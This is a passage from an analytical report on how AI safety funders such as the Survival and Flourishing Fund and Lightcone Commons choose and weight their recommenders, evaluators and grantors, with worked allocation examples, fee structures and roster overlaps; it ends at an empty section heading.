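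Recommenders are anonymous unless they choose otherwise, and they can change their minds during the round. Half of them agreed to be named in 2024, and nine of twelve did in 2025. Anonymity spares recommenders the lobbying that the Future Fund's regrantors feared, though SFF also lets them approach organisations and encourage them to apply. SFF publishes how much money followed the advice of each group of recommenders, but not how much followed each person's. Outsiders therefore can't build a record for an individual recommender, as they can for a Manifund regrantor, unless that person publishes their own figures, which SFF allows.

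SFF tells recommenders to expect about 30 hours of work, according to *SFF is very suboptimal* by Zach Stein-Perlman, who served in 2026. At that rate, twelve recommenders would spend 360 hours on a round worth up to $28 million. A commenter asked whether SFF pays its recommenders, and how much, but neither the organisers' reply to the post nor the FAQ mentions pay. Pay could affect who accepts, since people with savings or a flexible employer can more easily spare 30 unpaid hours.

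### Reserving seats for different outlooks

In 2024 SFF divided its panel into three tracks, and six recommenders now serve on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track and three on the Fairness Track. Freedom Track recommenders look for projects that protect free speech, privacy, property and territories' right to govern themselves as AI spreads. Fairness Track recommenders focus on monopolies in AI, discrimination, and people outside rich countries who have little say over the technology.

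SFF argues in *S-Process Tracks* that each of these values is usually championed by one side of politics, so a panel looking for consensus may neglect both, even if everyone would benefit from them. It therefore wants applicants to have reviewers who "specifically espouse that value". SFF reserves half its seats for people with particular outlooks, whereas EA Funds planned to appoint mostly on performance.

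Inviting the Fairness recommenders clearly changed who got money, because they found projects that the others would not have funded. In 2024 they alone recommended the grants of $326,000 for an AI governance laboratory at Brown University and $365,000 for the work of Emma Pierson, a professor at Berkeley. In 2025 they alone recommended the $195,000 grant to the AI & Democracy Foundation.

However, reserving seats did not guarantee a set amount of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 estimates for each track were very different from the results.

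| Track in 2025 | Recommenders | Estimate | Result | Average per recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $6 million to $12 million | $14.97 million | $2.5 million |
| Freedom | 3 | $2 million to $4 million | $13.99 million | $4.7 million |
| Fairness | 3 | $2 million to $4 million | $1.8 million | $0.6 million |

Another $3.58 million was allocated by averaging everyone's opinions. The typical Freedom recommender thus had almost eight times as much influence as the typical Fairness recommender, though the jobs had looked the same when they accepted them.

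The Freedom Track's share of the money rose from 17% in 2024 to 41% in 2025, even though at least two of its three recommenders were the same. Perhaps Tallinn had come to trust them more, they had found better projects, or the third recommender accounted for the increase. SFF hasn't published the weights that would show which explanation is right.

The Freedom recommenders also supported projects outside their track. Applicants could flag a project for either special track or both, and the projects flagged for freedom received a total of $11.8 million from all groups of recommenders. Since $14 million was distributed on the Freedom recommenders' advice, at least $2.2 million of it must have gone to projects not flagged for freedom. Their largest recommendation was $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the Main Track recommenders would have given $46,000. SFF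 acknowledged that recommenders had crossed track boundaries so often that the tracks meant less than before.

SFF seems to have recruited people with different outlooks, but the Freedom Track worked partly as a second panel for general AI safety projects. That may have been good for AI safety, but applicants who read the track's description would have had a poor idea of what its recommenders would fund.

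### The public call for names in 2026

SFF planned three extra rounds for 2026, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own recommenders and $2 million to $4 million in funding. It needed experts its usual contacts might not know, so it asked readers of LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, to suggest people or networks by email.

In the request, SFF listed the expertise it wanted for human self-enhancement, including stem cell research, mRNA treatments, brain-computer interfaces, and brain preservation and scanning. For animal welfare, it was interested in people who use AI to help animals or who want AI systems to value animals. For the two special tracks, it sought candidates such as lawyers and campaigners who work against concentrations of power, advocates for free speech, people who resist monopolies in AI, and diplomats who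 can defuse conflicts arising from discrimination.

SFF listed no expertise for the Main Track, which has six of the Main Round's twelve seats and an expected $10 million to $20 million. It widened its search slightly for the seats where it lacked contacts, but apparently kept filling the seats with the most AI safety money as before. Asking on LessWrong also limited who would see the request, because a climate scientist or trade lawyer is unlikely to read the site, though some of its readers would know one.

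A suggestion only brings a name to the organisers' attention. In the announcements of the three themed rounds, SFF also welcomed comments from "potential Recommender candidates", so people could presumably put themselves forward. It promised to select recommenders for those rounds carefully, based on relevant backgrounds and expertise. It has said less about how it selects them for the Main Track, and it hasn't explained how it would choose between two people with suitable backgrounds.

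SFF expected to announce recommendations for the Main Round in September 2026 and for the themed rounds by the end of November. Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz have written publicly about serving in the Main Round.

### How advice becomes money

The second stage of selection happens in the S-process, short for "simulation process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls it that because recommenders and funders can simulate many ways of delegating the money before anyone commits to one.

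Recommenders first skim the applications and choose some to study. For each one they like, they tell the software how much good they think each extra dollar would do. They set the value of the first dollar and the amount of funding at which another dollar would be worth nothing, and they can curve the line between those two points. If a recommender values a project's first dollar at 8 and thinks extra money would be worth nothing beyond $400,000, the 200,000th dollar has a value of 4 on a straight line.

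The software then goes through the recommenders in turn, repeatedly letting each allocate a little money to whichever project that person values most at that moment. As a project receives more money, the recommender values its next dollar less, until their second favourite becomes the better use of the money. Everyone can see the provisional results. The recommenders vote on which disagreements to discuss, argue about them in meetings, and revise their figures until the last meeting ends.

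A recommender gains nothing by inflating all their values proportionally. If they multiply every value by ten, their projects stay in the same order and the software spends their share in the same way. The size of that share depends on the funder.

Tallinn rates the recommenders with the same kind of figures. He sets a value for the first dollar allocated on each person's advice and decides how quickly that value falls with each further dollar. He can read their notes and review their discussions first. The simulation then assigns his money in small slices, perhaps $1,000 each. Each slice goes to the favourite project of the recommender whose next dollar he values most.

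SFF designed the S-process so that it usually funds a project that only one recommender loves, provided the funder trusts that recommender enough. Other recommenders can publicly disown a grant by adding an asterisk. In 2025, Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, received a recommendation of $667,000 with two asterisks beside its name.

In 2024 SFF added a counterweight, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", an imaginary recommender whose figures are the equally weighted average of everyone else's. It helps projects that many recommenders like but none strongly favours. FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, got $919,000 in 2025, of which $676,000 came from this average and $243,000 from the three tracks.

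### A worked example

Suppose a funder has $5 million and two recommenders, A and B. He values the first dollar given on A's advice at 10 and the first given on B's at 8. Each value falls by 2 for every $1 million given on that recommender's advice, because he expects both to recommend their best ideas first.

The first $1 million goes to A, whose next dollar is worth more than B's. At that point, the value of A's next dollar has dropped to 8, the same as B's first. A and B then split the remaining $4 million equally, so A ends up with $3 million and B with $2 million.

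The same answer comes from an equation. If A gets *a* million and B gets *b* million, the funder does best when A's last dollar is worth the same as B's, so 10 − 2*a* = 8 − 2*b*. Since *a* + *b* = 5, *a* is 3 and *b* is 2, and each last dollar is worth 4.

With only $1 million to give, the funder would send everything to A. B would have done the same work and had no effect, although the funder trusts B almost as much. With more than $9 million, he would run out of uses he values, since A's curve reaches zero at $5 million and B's at $4 million. A small difference in trust can therefore matter a lot in a small round and very little in a large one. Recommenders don't know the total in advance, which helps explain why they can't predict their own influence.

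Real rounds are more complicated than this example. They have twelve recommenders rather than two, plus the synthetic average, and several recommenders may want to fund the same project. If A's money funds it first, B's money goes to a project B likes less, so the list of grants made on B's advice may look odd even to B. SFF also subtracts early grants a project has already received. In 2025 it gave a boost to projects that agreed to take part of their money as a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also contribute. The example also treats the funder's figures as fixed, but he can change them as he watches the recommenders argue.

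Tallinn can also ignore the result. In 2023 the S-process recommended $223,000 for Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Tallinn had already decided on his own to give it $1 million. SFF presents this freedom as an advantage, since a funder who only wants information can use the process without being bound by it.

That year's grants also show how much the outcome depends on who weights the recommenders. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on risks from AI, was a funder alongside Tallinn and had the same six recommenders. Its listed grants totalled about $1.5 million and went to four organisations. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy group, got $769,000 of that, while its recommended share of Tallinn's money was $60,000. The two funders' choices weren't independent, because a project that one has paid for needs less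 from the other. But with several funders, a recommender whom one distrusts may still be trusted by another. Since 2024, only Tallinn's opinion of the recommenders has counted.

### Speculation grantors

An application normally needs a speculation grant before the recommenders see it. Speculation grantors, or "speculators", can make these fast early grants with Tallinn's money. Only an application with one is sure of a place in the round, and more than 95% of the applications SFF evaluated in past rounds had one. Recommenders can add an application that lacks one, but they rarely do.

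SFF describes speculation grantors as trusted people chosen by Tallinn or one of SFF's advisers, and gives no other criteria. According to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, there were about 40 of them in early 2025, typically with budgets of $400,000 each. Their combined budget was about $20 million, up from $4 million at the start.

Of the 18 speculation grantors who had agreed to be listed, six were also among the twelve recommenders SFF named in 2024 or 2025. SFF evidently draws on the same group of trusted people for both roles. It's unclear whether it invites good speculation grantors to become recommenders or chooses the same people independently for each role.

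Unlike recommenders, speculation grantors have their own budgets, which SFF adjusts by formula. SFF gives the example of Alice, a grantor with $200,000 who gives $50,000 to an organisation, reducing her budget to $150,000. In the next round, the recommenders value that organisation along with all the others, and the software calculates what Alice's $50,000 was worth compared with the best dollars in the round. If Alice is also a recommender, the calculation excludes her own valuations.

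Suppose the value comes to $33,000. Tallinn separately decides how much to put back into the program, and here he puts back three dollars for every dollar of value. Alice gets $99,000, which raises her budget to $249,000. At that rate, a grant a third as good as the best in the round would leave her no worse off. The amount Tallinn puts back determines whether budgets grow overall, and the recommenders' opinions determine which grow fastest.

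Manifund has published no such rule for its top-ups. The advantage of SFF's rule is that Alice can't raise her budget by winning over the staff. Its weakness is that the next panel judges her grant within months, usually before the project has produced much. This rewards a grantor more for guessing what the recommenders will like than for being right about a project they misunderstand. Alice may still fund such projects, but her budget will shrink if she does.

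The speculation grantors may also be too lenient to act as a filter. Any one of the 40 can let an application through, and they have money they are supposed to spend. In April and May 2026 they approved more than $8 million. About 200 proposals reached the recommenders, up from about 120 in 2025.

### A recommender's complaint

Stein-Perlman, who created AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, was one of the six Main Track recommenders who faced that pile. He thinks SFF does far more good than harm and that its grants probably achieve over half of what a better system could with the same money. Several of his complaints in *SFF is very suboptimal* are about the people involved, and others cover the software, the application form and the slow decisions.

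He thought several of his fellow recommenders were "predictably bad choices". Many lacked experience or information about grantmaking, and most, like him, had never done the job. SFF gave them little training, and by default they had no access to what professional grantmakers know about the applicants.

Stein-Perlman's best evidence is that one recommender, whom he considered smart and experienced, had entered figures for the curves that put the value of extra money at zero for every applicant once it had $1.7 million. When he objected, the recommender changed some of them. Someone from the same round replied that they might be the person he meant and that the figures had made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of his post. Stein-Perlman also believed that most of the panel didn't understand matching pledges, which SFF explained in detail only at the end.

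The required work took him much longer than 30 hours. SFF asked recommenders to spend one hour scoring their interest in 150 to 200 applications, or about 20 seconds each, and then to enter evaluations for at least 50. Spending all 30 hours on those evaluations would have allowed at most 36 minutes for each. Because Tallinn sets the weights at the end, recommenders who want more influence also have a reason to keep working.

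Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process for SFF, replied in the comments with details about the software and the workload.

| Complaint | Reply |
|---|---|
| The work takes much more than 30 hours | The requirements were the same as in 2025, apart from about 80 more proposals to skim |
| Recommenders don't divide up the work | They can claim proposals in the app, and need opinions on only 50 |
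| The software deletes notes | The log showed four damaged notes, and earlier versions could be restored |
| SFF doesn't interview its users | It does, and more interviews would be valuable |
| Several recommenders were predictably bad choices | No answer |
| Most were new and had little training | No answer |

The answer about hours doesn't really address the complaint, since the 2025 round may also have taken more than 30 hours. The organisers' silence about selection is easier to understand, because they could hardly say in public which of twelve people, some of them anonymous, they regretted inviting. But they could have explained how they choose and prepare recommenders without naming anyone. They did promise to collect feedback and interview recommenders as the round ended.

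Readers can't check Stein-Perlman's judgement of his colleagues either, because he named nobody and didn't say what should have warned the organisers. He may partly have meant people whose priorities he disagreed with, and SFF's tracks are designed to produce such disagreement. His claim about inexperience is better supported, because rotation makes inexperience likely and he counted himself among the beginners. He also predicted that at least three of the other five Main Track recommenders would call the experience negative overall, which SFF could test by surveying them.

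### A more favourable view

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, first served as a recommender in 2021 and has served three more times since. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* he called Stein-Perlman's specific criticisms valid but said he still viewed SFF positively overall. He said the 2026 round had better tools, more money and much better projects than earlier rounds, and he would have been happy for his choices to receive far more than the round could provide. He also credits SFF with keeping recommenders honest, saying that everyone agrees not to game the system and that SFF excludes people who try.

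His account of the workload was, if anything, more worrying than Stein-Perlman's. He has consistently spent more than the suggested 30 hours, sometimes several times more. Although he knew the method well and had evaluated many of the 2026 applicants before, he still felt short of time. With over 200 applications, he thought the process was "clearly breaking down".

If an expert with experience of three earlier rounds can't keep up, better training would not be enough for a beginner. SFF would have to give recommenders fewer applications or more time. It could also invite more people back, which would preserve some knowledge of the applicants but bring in fewer fresh opinions. Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz agree about most of the facts and differ mainly in what they compare SFF with. Stein-Perlman compares it with a better version of the same idea, while Mowshowitz compares it with the ordinary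 foundations that new donors might otherwise set up, which he expects to be slow and cautious and to make the same mistakes as one another.

Both men hoped that Lightcone Commons, the newer platform that uses the same method, would do better, and Mowshowitz had agreed to work for it as an evaluator. He wrote his assessment of SFF in a post encouraging donors to join.

### Can good weighting repair a poor invitation?

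Stein-Perlman conceded that a few bad recommenders might do no harm in theory, because the funder can disregard them, but he still expected the choice of people to matter. The earlier example shows why he is probably right.

Suppose the organisers invite C instead of B. C's first dollar is worth only 3 to the funder, and the value again falls by 2 with each $1 million spent. Adding up the value of every dollar spent gives a total for each case.

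| Who joins A | Money following A | Money following the other person | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, whom the funder judges correctly | $3 million | $2 million | 33 |
| C, whom the funder judges correctly | $4.25 million | $0.75 million | 26 |
| C, whom the funder mistakes for B | $3 million | $2 million | 23 |
| Nobody | $5 million | None | 25 |

A funder who recognizes that C is weak does slightly better than he would with A alone. But he gets about a fifth less value than he would have with B, because no weighting can recover the projects B would have found. A funder who mistakes C for B does worse than if he had invited nobody.

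The weights therefore protect well against bad advice, but they can't make up for advice the funder never receives. They also depend on what he can observe. Tallinn can watch a recommender answer objections, which may tell him more than a work test would, but he can't yet see how the grants turn out. A confident speaker with poor judgement might also impress him more than a hesitant one who is right.

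Tallinn also cannot fix a recommender's mistakes by adjusting that person's weight. A recommender might believe an organisation could use $3 million well but submit a curve that drops to zero at $1.7 million. If Tallinn trusts this recommender and gives them more weight, the extra money goes to projects they like less than that organisation. Somebody has to notice the mistake in the curve, as Stein-Perlman did.

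Even a recommender whom Tallinn ignores has some influence, because the synthetic average weights all twelve recommenders equally, and $3.58 million was allocated according to it in 2025. A twelfth of that is about $300,000, six times the starting budget of one of Manifund's smaller regrantors in 2023. This is only a rough measure of one person's influence, because the average depends on how all twelve sets of figures combine.

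The arrangement makes it easier for the funder to discover a bad choice. SFF's recommenders, who leave after a few months, compete for the donor's trust and so have reason to point out each other's errors. Staff at an ordinary foundation share a reputation, which gives them reason to defend one another's work to the donor. Commenters on Stein-Perlman's post noted that people who help give away a foundation's money rarely criticise the foundation in public.

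SFF could also learn more about how well it chooses recommenders than any of the other programs can, because its recommenders put numbers on the same projects before the results are known. A regrantor's record includes only the grants they made, but SFF has each recommender's opinion of many projects that somebody else funded, and of some that nobody did. It could ask independent reviewers which projects from the 2021 and 2023 rounds had succeeded, and see whose figures came closest. That would help the organisers decide whom to invite again, and help Tallinn decide whom to follow.

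## Lightcone Commons: funders choose among evaluators

At SFF, a recommender's influence depends on one donor's opinion. Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 so that many donors could use a similar method, each deciding which evaluators to follow. His nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs LessWrong and had helped build SFF's software.

### Three ways in

In *Lightcone Commons*, his announcement of the platform, Habryka says that anyone not brought in by a funder can become an evaluator only if he decides to "personally select" them. He mentions no application form, test or interview.

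Habryka says he looks for expertise, competence and a strong track record. On its site, Lightcone Commons promises donors evaluators with "strong reputations", chosen from people its staff met through earlier grant programs and running LessWrong. A reputation is easier to acquire than a record of good grants, and Habryka's own list leans towards reputation.

He named seven evaluators for the first round: Zvi Mowshowitz, Yafah Edelman, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Caleb Parikh, Elizabeth Van Nostrand (the blogger whom a Future Fund regrantor supported in 2022) and himself. Katja Grace had agreed to join later, and he listed ten more people he hoped to recruit. He described each of the 18 in about a line. Eight of the descriptions mention the person's writing and only four mention making grants or judging charities, though they leave out some relevant experience. For example, the Survival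 and Flourishing Fund says Mowshowitz and Soares were both recommenders in 2025.

A funder can also bring an evaluator. The funder has to take an onboarding call with Habryka, agree to handle applicants' information carefully, and think there is a substantial chance they will give at least $50,000 in the round. Foundations can enrol their own staff, and a whole organisation can serve as an evaluator. Other funders may then follow the new evaluator too, so an evaluator that only one funder has vetted could end up directing money from several.

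The third way to join is as a direct grantor, who gets a budget for making immediate grants. Any funder can give anyone such a budget. Direct grantors can ask to appear on a list for other funders, and Habryka suggests that funders who want their own program start with that list. A direct grantor invited by one funder may therefore receive budgets from others.

Nobody on the platform can block a grant that someone else wants to make. Habryka may refuse to process one through his own nonprofit or company, but the funder can still pay the recipient directly. He thinks people who disagree strongly should be able to share costs where their tastes overlap. Because nobody has a veto, one careless funder relying on one careless evaluator can fund a harmful project.

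### How a funder chooses

Funders rank evaluators much as Tallinn does at SFF, following each one only until another evaluator's next recommendation looks better. Before committing money, a funder can read every application and almost every assessment, watch evaluators debate, and simulate where the money would go under each evaluator.

Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a donor with $3 million and another with $1 million both want a project to get $100,000. The first pays $75,000 and the second pays $25,000. If the second donor wants it to get $150,000, they pay the last $50,000 alone. Evaluators who agree on a project share its cost in the same way, so an evaluator can support more projects on a given budget when others like the same ones.

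Habryka estimates two or three hours for donors who have a trusted evaluator and about ten for those who don't, which suggests that the system favours people donors already know. Ten hours split among the seven evaluators named for the first round is about 85 minutes each, or 33 minutes if everyone on Habryka's two lists took part.

In that time, a donor can find out whether an evaluator reasons clearly and shares the donor's priorities, but can check only a few of the evaluator's judgements about projects. Habryka advises donors to read what the evaluators have written elsewhere. He also warns that evaluators who use a pseudonym will probably attract less money from new funders, who can't easily look them up outside the platform. A pseudonym would matter much less if donors chose evaluators mainly on the quality of their assessments.

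Public writing is still useful evidence. A blogger who has argued and made predictions for ten years has been wrong in public many times, and donors can see how they responded to their mistakes. But donors can rarely tell from a blog whether its author can predict which two-person research teams will finish their projects.

Demonstrated skill could matter more as the platform ages, because evaluators can stay on and every funder and evaluator can see their rankings by default. A donor joining in 2028 could look up which projects an evaluator favoured in 2026 and check how those projects turned out.

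Evaluators can also specialise, because Habryka dropped SFF's requirements to attend meetings and skim every application. Mowshowitz, for example, planned to leave out projects outside his main interests. Specialising lets a donor follow one evaluator on policy and another on technical research, but evaluators are harder to compare when they may have judged different projects. Evaluators who skip the debates can expect less money, because donors will know less about them.

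Lightcone's staff read each application as it arrives and rate it from one to five stars before any evaluator starts work. A reader asked Habryka whether these ratings would steer funding according to the staff's own criteria. The ratings probably will to some extent, since evaluators with many applications to read have an obvious reason to start with those rated five stars.

### The 2% fee

Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, paid on top of the grants. If the work takes 50 hours, an evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000, or $400 an hour. One who directs $100,000 earns $2,000, or $40 an hour, which is what EA Funds offered its managers in 2021. An evaluator whom no funder chooses earns nothing, though the job takes at least 40 hours at the start.

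Lightcone Commons predicts on its site that evaluators' 2% fees will come to a little less than industry salaries but more than almost anything else in the nonprofit world pays. It charges another 3% for running the platform and reduces both fees for very large donors. A funder who brings an employee as an evaluator can waive the 2%, or the employer can keep it.

For a given amount of money, an evaluator earns the same fee whichever projects they rank highest, so they have no financial reason to prefer one large grant to ten small ones, or to favour an applicant who asks for more. The Future Fund's pay scheme did give its regrantors such reasons.

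But the fee does reward winning over funders. Suppose an evaluator privately thinks their good ideas run out after $1 million. If they admit it and the funder sends the next $1 million to a rival, they lose $20,000 in fees. Evaluators also gain by finding faults in a rival's list, which helps the funder if the faults are real. Spending another 20 hours checking applicants' claims will raise an evaluator's income only if funders notice the difference.

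Mowshowitz wrote that an SFF recommender might spend 30 hours allocating as much money as they will earn in their life, which makes it hard to know when to stop. Lightcone Commons never closes, so he could always be tempted to study another organisation or try to steer more funding. He reminds himself that people trust his judgement because he spends his time understanding things and writing about them. He also worried that the role might distort his thinking and that of other evaluators, although he had not noticed this happening at SFF.

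### Direct grantors and their refunds

Lightcone's earlier grant program, in 2023, had "venture evaluators" who could fund urgent applications without waiting for the round to finish, according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*. Lightcone Commons adds a rule for refilling its evaluators' budgets.

Suppose a direct grantor with $50,000 gives $10,000 to a project, leaving $40,000. In the next round, funders and the evaluators they follow allocate $60,000 to the same project. The first $10,000 of that goes back into the grantor's budget, and the project receives the other $50,000. The project has then received $60,000 in total, and the grantor has $50,000 to use again. If the funders and evaluators allocate nothing to the project, the grantor stays at $40,000.

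This selects grantors by results, because those whose choices nobody else supports run out of money without anyone dismissing them. A grantor with a $50,000 budget who makes $10,000 grants runs out after five that aren't refunded. On average, that would take about 25 grants if 80% of the grantor's projects win support, and about six if 20% do. Funders can speed up the selection by giving more to grantors whose projects later look excellent. They can also partly refund a grant whose project narrowly missed winning support.

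Like SFF's speculation grantors, grantors at Lightcone Commons are judged only on whether other people like the project a few months later. But SFF's refunds vary with how good a grant looks, while the basic rule at Lightcone Commons refunds grants to barely acceptable and brilliant projects equally, as long as each project attracts at least as much as the grantor gave. Unless funders regularly add bonuses, a grantor's safest course is to pay early for projects the evaluators would support anyway. Applicants would still get their money sooner, but the grantor wouldn't have found any projects the evaluators would have missed.

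Habryka's announcement doesn't mention a rule like SFF's against counting a grantor's own valuations. Such a rule would matter if someone held a direct budget and also served as an evaluator ranking the same projects.

Direct grants were to play only a small part in the first round. In later rounds, Habryka wants most successful applicants to receive at least some money within a week or two of applying. Direct grantors would then be the first to judge most projects, and how funders choose these grantors would matter much more.

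### The first round

In July, Habryka published a tentative list of funders.

| Funder | Planned for round one |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5 million |
| Anonymous donor | at least $3 million |
| Second anonymous donor | at least $2 million |
| LTFF | about $2 million |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) | about $2 million |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | about $200,000 |
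| Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $100,000 |

These sums total roughly $24 million, near the top of Habryka's forecast. Tallinn and Moskovitz together planned to provide more than 60% of it. Without Moskovitz, the others' pledges came to about $9.3 million, slightly too little to meet Tallinn's condition for giving his $10 million. Moskovitz planned to give $10 million over the first year if the first round went well.

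Because so much of the money came from two people, an evaluator's influence depended heavily on whether either of them followed the evaluator's advice. An evaluator who directed all of Tallinn's money would have controlled about 40% of the round and earned a $200,000 fee at the standard rate. One whom only Telleen-Lawton trusted would have directed at most $200,000 and earned $4,000.

Lightcone Commons has since decided the grants and posted a report on its site about what the round funded. The July list records what funders intended to give, since they could change their amounts or leave until the round closed. Once they locked in their choices, they had two months to pay, and Habryka said he would permanently bar anyone who didn't.

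According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*, funders and evaluators decide how much to make public. Funders can publish the grants they made, and evaluators can publish their rankings and how much of each recommendation received funding. People outside the platform can therefore compare all the evaluators only if every evaluator agrees to publish.

The platform has also begun to host funders' own programs. One is the Epistemics Fund, sponsored by Ought, the nonprofit that received the largest listed grant from a Future Fund regrantor. Applicants to the fund also enter the standard round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*.

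### People with several roles

Habryka chooses evaluators, talks to each new funder, runs the platform and evaluates projects himself. If funders keep changing their allocations in response to one another, he can broker a compromise or remove one of them. Funders can ignore his rankings, but a funder new to AI safety will probably speak to him before any other evaluator. His organisation also raises donations for itself, and he doesn't say in his announcement whether it can receive grants through the platform.

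He was also one of the LTFF's managers when they decided to spend much of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons. Parikh, who led the LTFF and runs the ARM Fund, was an evaluator while the two funds planned to contribute about $4 million, a sixth of the total.

*Closing the LTFF* defends the arrangement by arguing that donors had trusted these particular managers, so the managers should help allocate what was left. This is a good argument for the LTFF's own money, but it doesn't apply to the other funders' millions. Lowe Lundin, who heads the successor fund, was also to make recommendations, though the LTFF's managers kept the final decision.

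To avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, Lightcone waived its platform fee and the evaluators' fee on the LTFF's contribution. On $2 million, the waiver was worth $100,000. A reader of the announcement approved but thought bias in who receives the grants mattered more than fees. In such a small field, many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader considered this inevitable and acceptable, provided everyone recognises it.

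Several other evaluators work for organisations that seek donations, including Yudkowsky and Soares, who are both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Habryka's announcement doesn't cover whether evaluators may recommend their own employers. Having an employee in such a role doesn't always bring an organisation money, however. Soares was a recommender on SFF's Main Track in 2025, and that track's recommenders would have given his institute far less than the Freedom Track's did.

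Mowshowitz has been open about one such interest. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz and Balsa Research, 2026) reproduces a fundraising letter from Balsa Research, a policy nonprofit he advises and helps raise money for, which hoped to raise $650,000. He promised to follow the letter with his views on Lightcone Commons and his top picks for donors. Readers of the post can allow for his connection to Balsa when they weigh his other recommendations.

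Young would like evaluators to report conflicts of interest more thoroughly. He repeated second-hand stories, without naming anyone, that earlier regranting led groups of friends to perform for regrantors and that one regrantor gave money to people they found attractive. He suggested betting markets on whether each evaluator would fail to declare a conflict that people later judged important. Somebody would have to make that judgement before the bets could pay out. In the same discussion, Manifund's Austin Chen proposed an "AI safety court" that would settle disputes in the field and publish its reasons.

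## Backgrounds and networks of the people chosen

Staff of small nonprofits, most of them working on AI safety, hold more of these roles than any other group. Six rosters from 2021 to 2026 list 57 places. Three belong to people who stayed anonymous, and 45 people hold the other 54, some of them more than one.

| Main job | LTFF, 2021 | LTFF, later | Manifund, 2023 | Manifund, 2025 | SFF, 2025 | Lightcone Commons, 2026 |
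|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety or related nonprofit | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| AI company | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grantmaking | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| University | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Investing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing or publishing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Independent or other research | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Job not given, or anonymous | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
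| Total | 3 | 9 | 16 | 10 | 12 | 7 |

The programs' own biographies and lists give the jobs of the people who hold 47 of the places. Nonprofit staff hold 21 of those places, AI company staff five, university staff and students three, and an investor one.

Some of the entries rest on inference. The first column covers the three permanent managers whom Jonas_ and SamDeere announced and excludes the guests. The second covers nine EA Funds managers who appear to be the LTFF's, since EA Funds doesn't say which fund each manager serves. The Manifund entries cover the first 16 names on an old copy of its people page, which matches the 16 regrantors Manifund counted in its review of 2023. That copy lists Leopold Aschenbrenner under his later job as an investor. He appears here under AI companies because Manifund told Open Philanthropy in 2023 that it had a regrantor from OpenAI, and nobody else on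 the list fits.

The 2025 column covers the first ten regrantors Manifund announced that year, and it added others later. The Survival and Flourishing Fund named nine of its twelve recommenders but not their employers. Only Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz can be classified, because Lightcone Commons describes them in its own list. The Future Fund is missing because it kept its list secret. It had over twice as many regrantors as there are people on all six rosters combined.

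AI company staff hold five places, all of them among Manifund's 26. Professional grantmakers from outside the program hold only two, Aidan O'Gara's at Manifund and Caleb Parikh's at Lightcone Commons. The other four places in the grantmaking row belong to people who were working for the program itself: Linchuan Zhang and Parikh at EA Funds, and Austin Chen and Rachel Weinberg at Manifund.

### The same people in several programs

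Six of the 45 people appear on more than one program's roster. Evan Hubinger would be a seventh if the LTFF's 2021 column included guests.

| Person | Roles |
|---|---|
| Oliver Habryka | LTFF manager from 2018; founder of Lightcone Commons and one of its evaluators |
| Caleb Parikh | Head of the LTFF; Lightcone Commons evaluator |
| Adam Gleave | LTFF manager, 2020 to 2022; Manifund regrantor, 2023 |
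| Evan Hubinger | LTFF guest and later permanent manager; Manifund regrantor, 2023 |
| Thomas Larsen | LTFF manager; Manifund regrantor, 2025 |
| Nate Soares | SFF recommender, 2025; Lightcone Commons evaluator |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | SFF recommender in four rounds since 2021; Manifund regrantor, 2023; Lightcone Commons evaluator |

Overlap between programs is limited overall, at seven out of 45 people, but heavy at Lightcone Commons, where four of the seven evaluators have held a role in another program. Manifund's plans for 2026 overlap much less with Lightcone Commons. Of the 34 people Manifund would like to have, only Habryka is a confirmed Lightcone evaluator, though two others, Gavin Leech and Richard Ngo, are on the list of people Habryka hopes to recruit.

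Some of these people moved from one program to another, and others served in two at once. Gleave had left the LTFF before he became a regrantor, so he brought two years of experience to Manifund. *Closing the LTFF* says some of the fund's managers plan to continue through Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which would also retain their experience. Serving in two programs at once is more of a problem for applicants, because someone whom Habryka and Parikh rejected at the LTFF in spring 2026 could apply to Lightcone Commons that summer and face both of them again.

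Manifund gives Gleave's time at the LTFF as 2020 to 2022, so he was already a manager when the private search of 2020 and 2021 began, as were Habryka and Asya Bergal. EA Funds received 66 new applications across three funds, but all three permanent seats at the LTFF went to people who already held one, and the new people joined as guests. The existing managers may have been the best candidates.

Aschenbrenner, who ran the Future Fund's regranting program and had designed it with Nick Beckstead, became one of Manifund's first regrantors after the fund collapsed. The anonymous donor who provided most of Manifund's money had liked the Future Fund's system and nominated the five regrantors with the largest budgets. Manifund identifies four of them as Aschenbrenner, Gleave, Hubinger and Dan Hendrycks. The fifth was very probably Tristan Hume of Anthropic.

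The programs have shared money as well as people. Manifund funded its smaller regrantors' budgets mainly from a grant it received through SFF. The LTFF's ties to Open Philanthropy were closer. Its chair, Bergal, worked for both, and EA Funds disclosed that Open Philanthropy had supplied a substantial share of the LTFF's budget and all of EA Funds' operating budget over the previous year. Linch and colleagues nonetheless listed some independence from Open Philanthropy's outlook among the LTFF's main merits, though such independence is harder to maintain when the same person works for both.

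### Shared employers, trading and student groups

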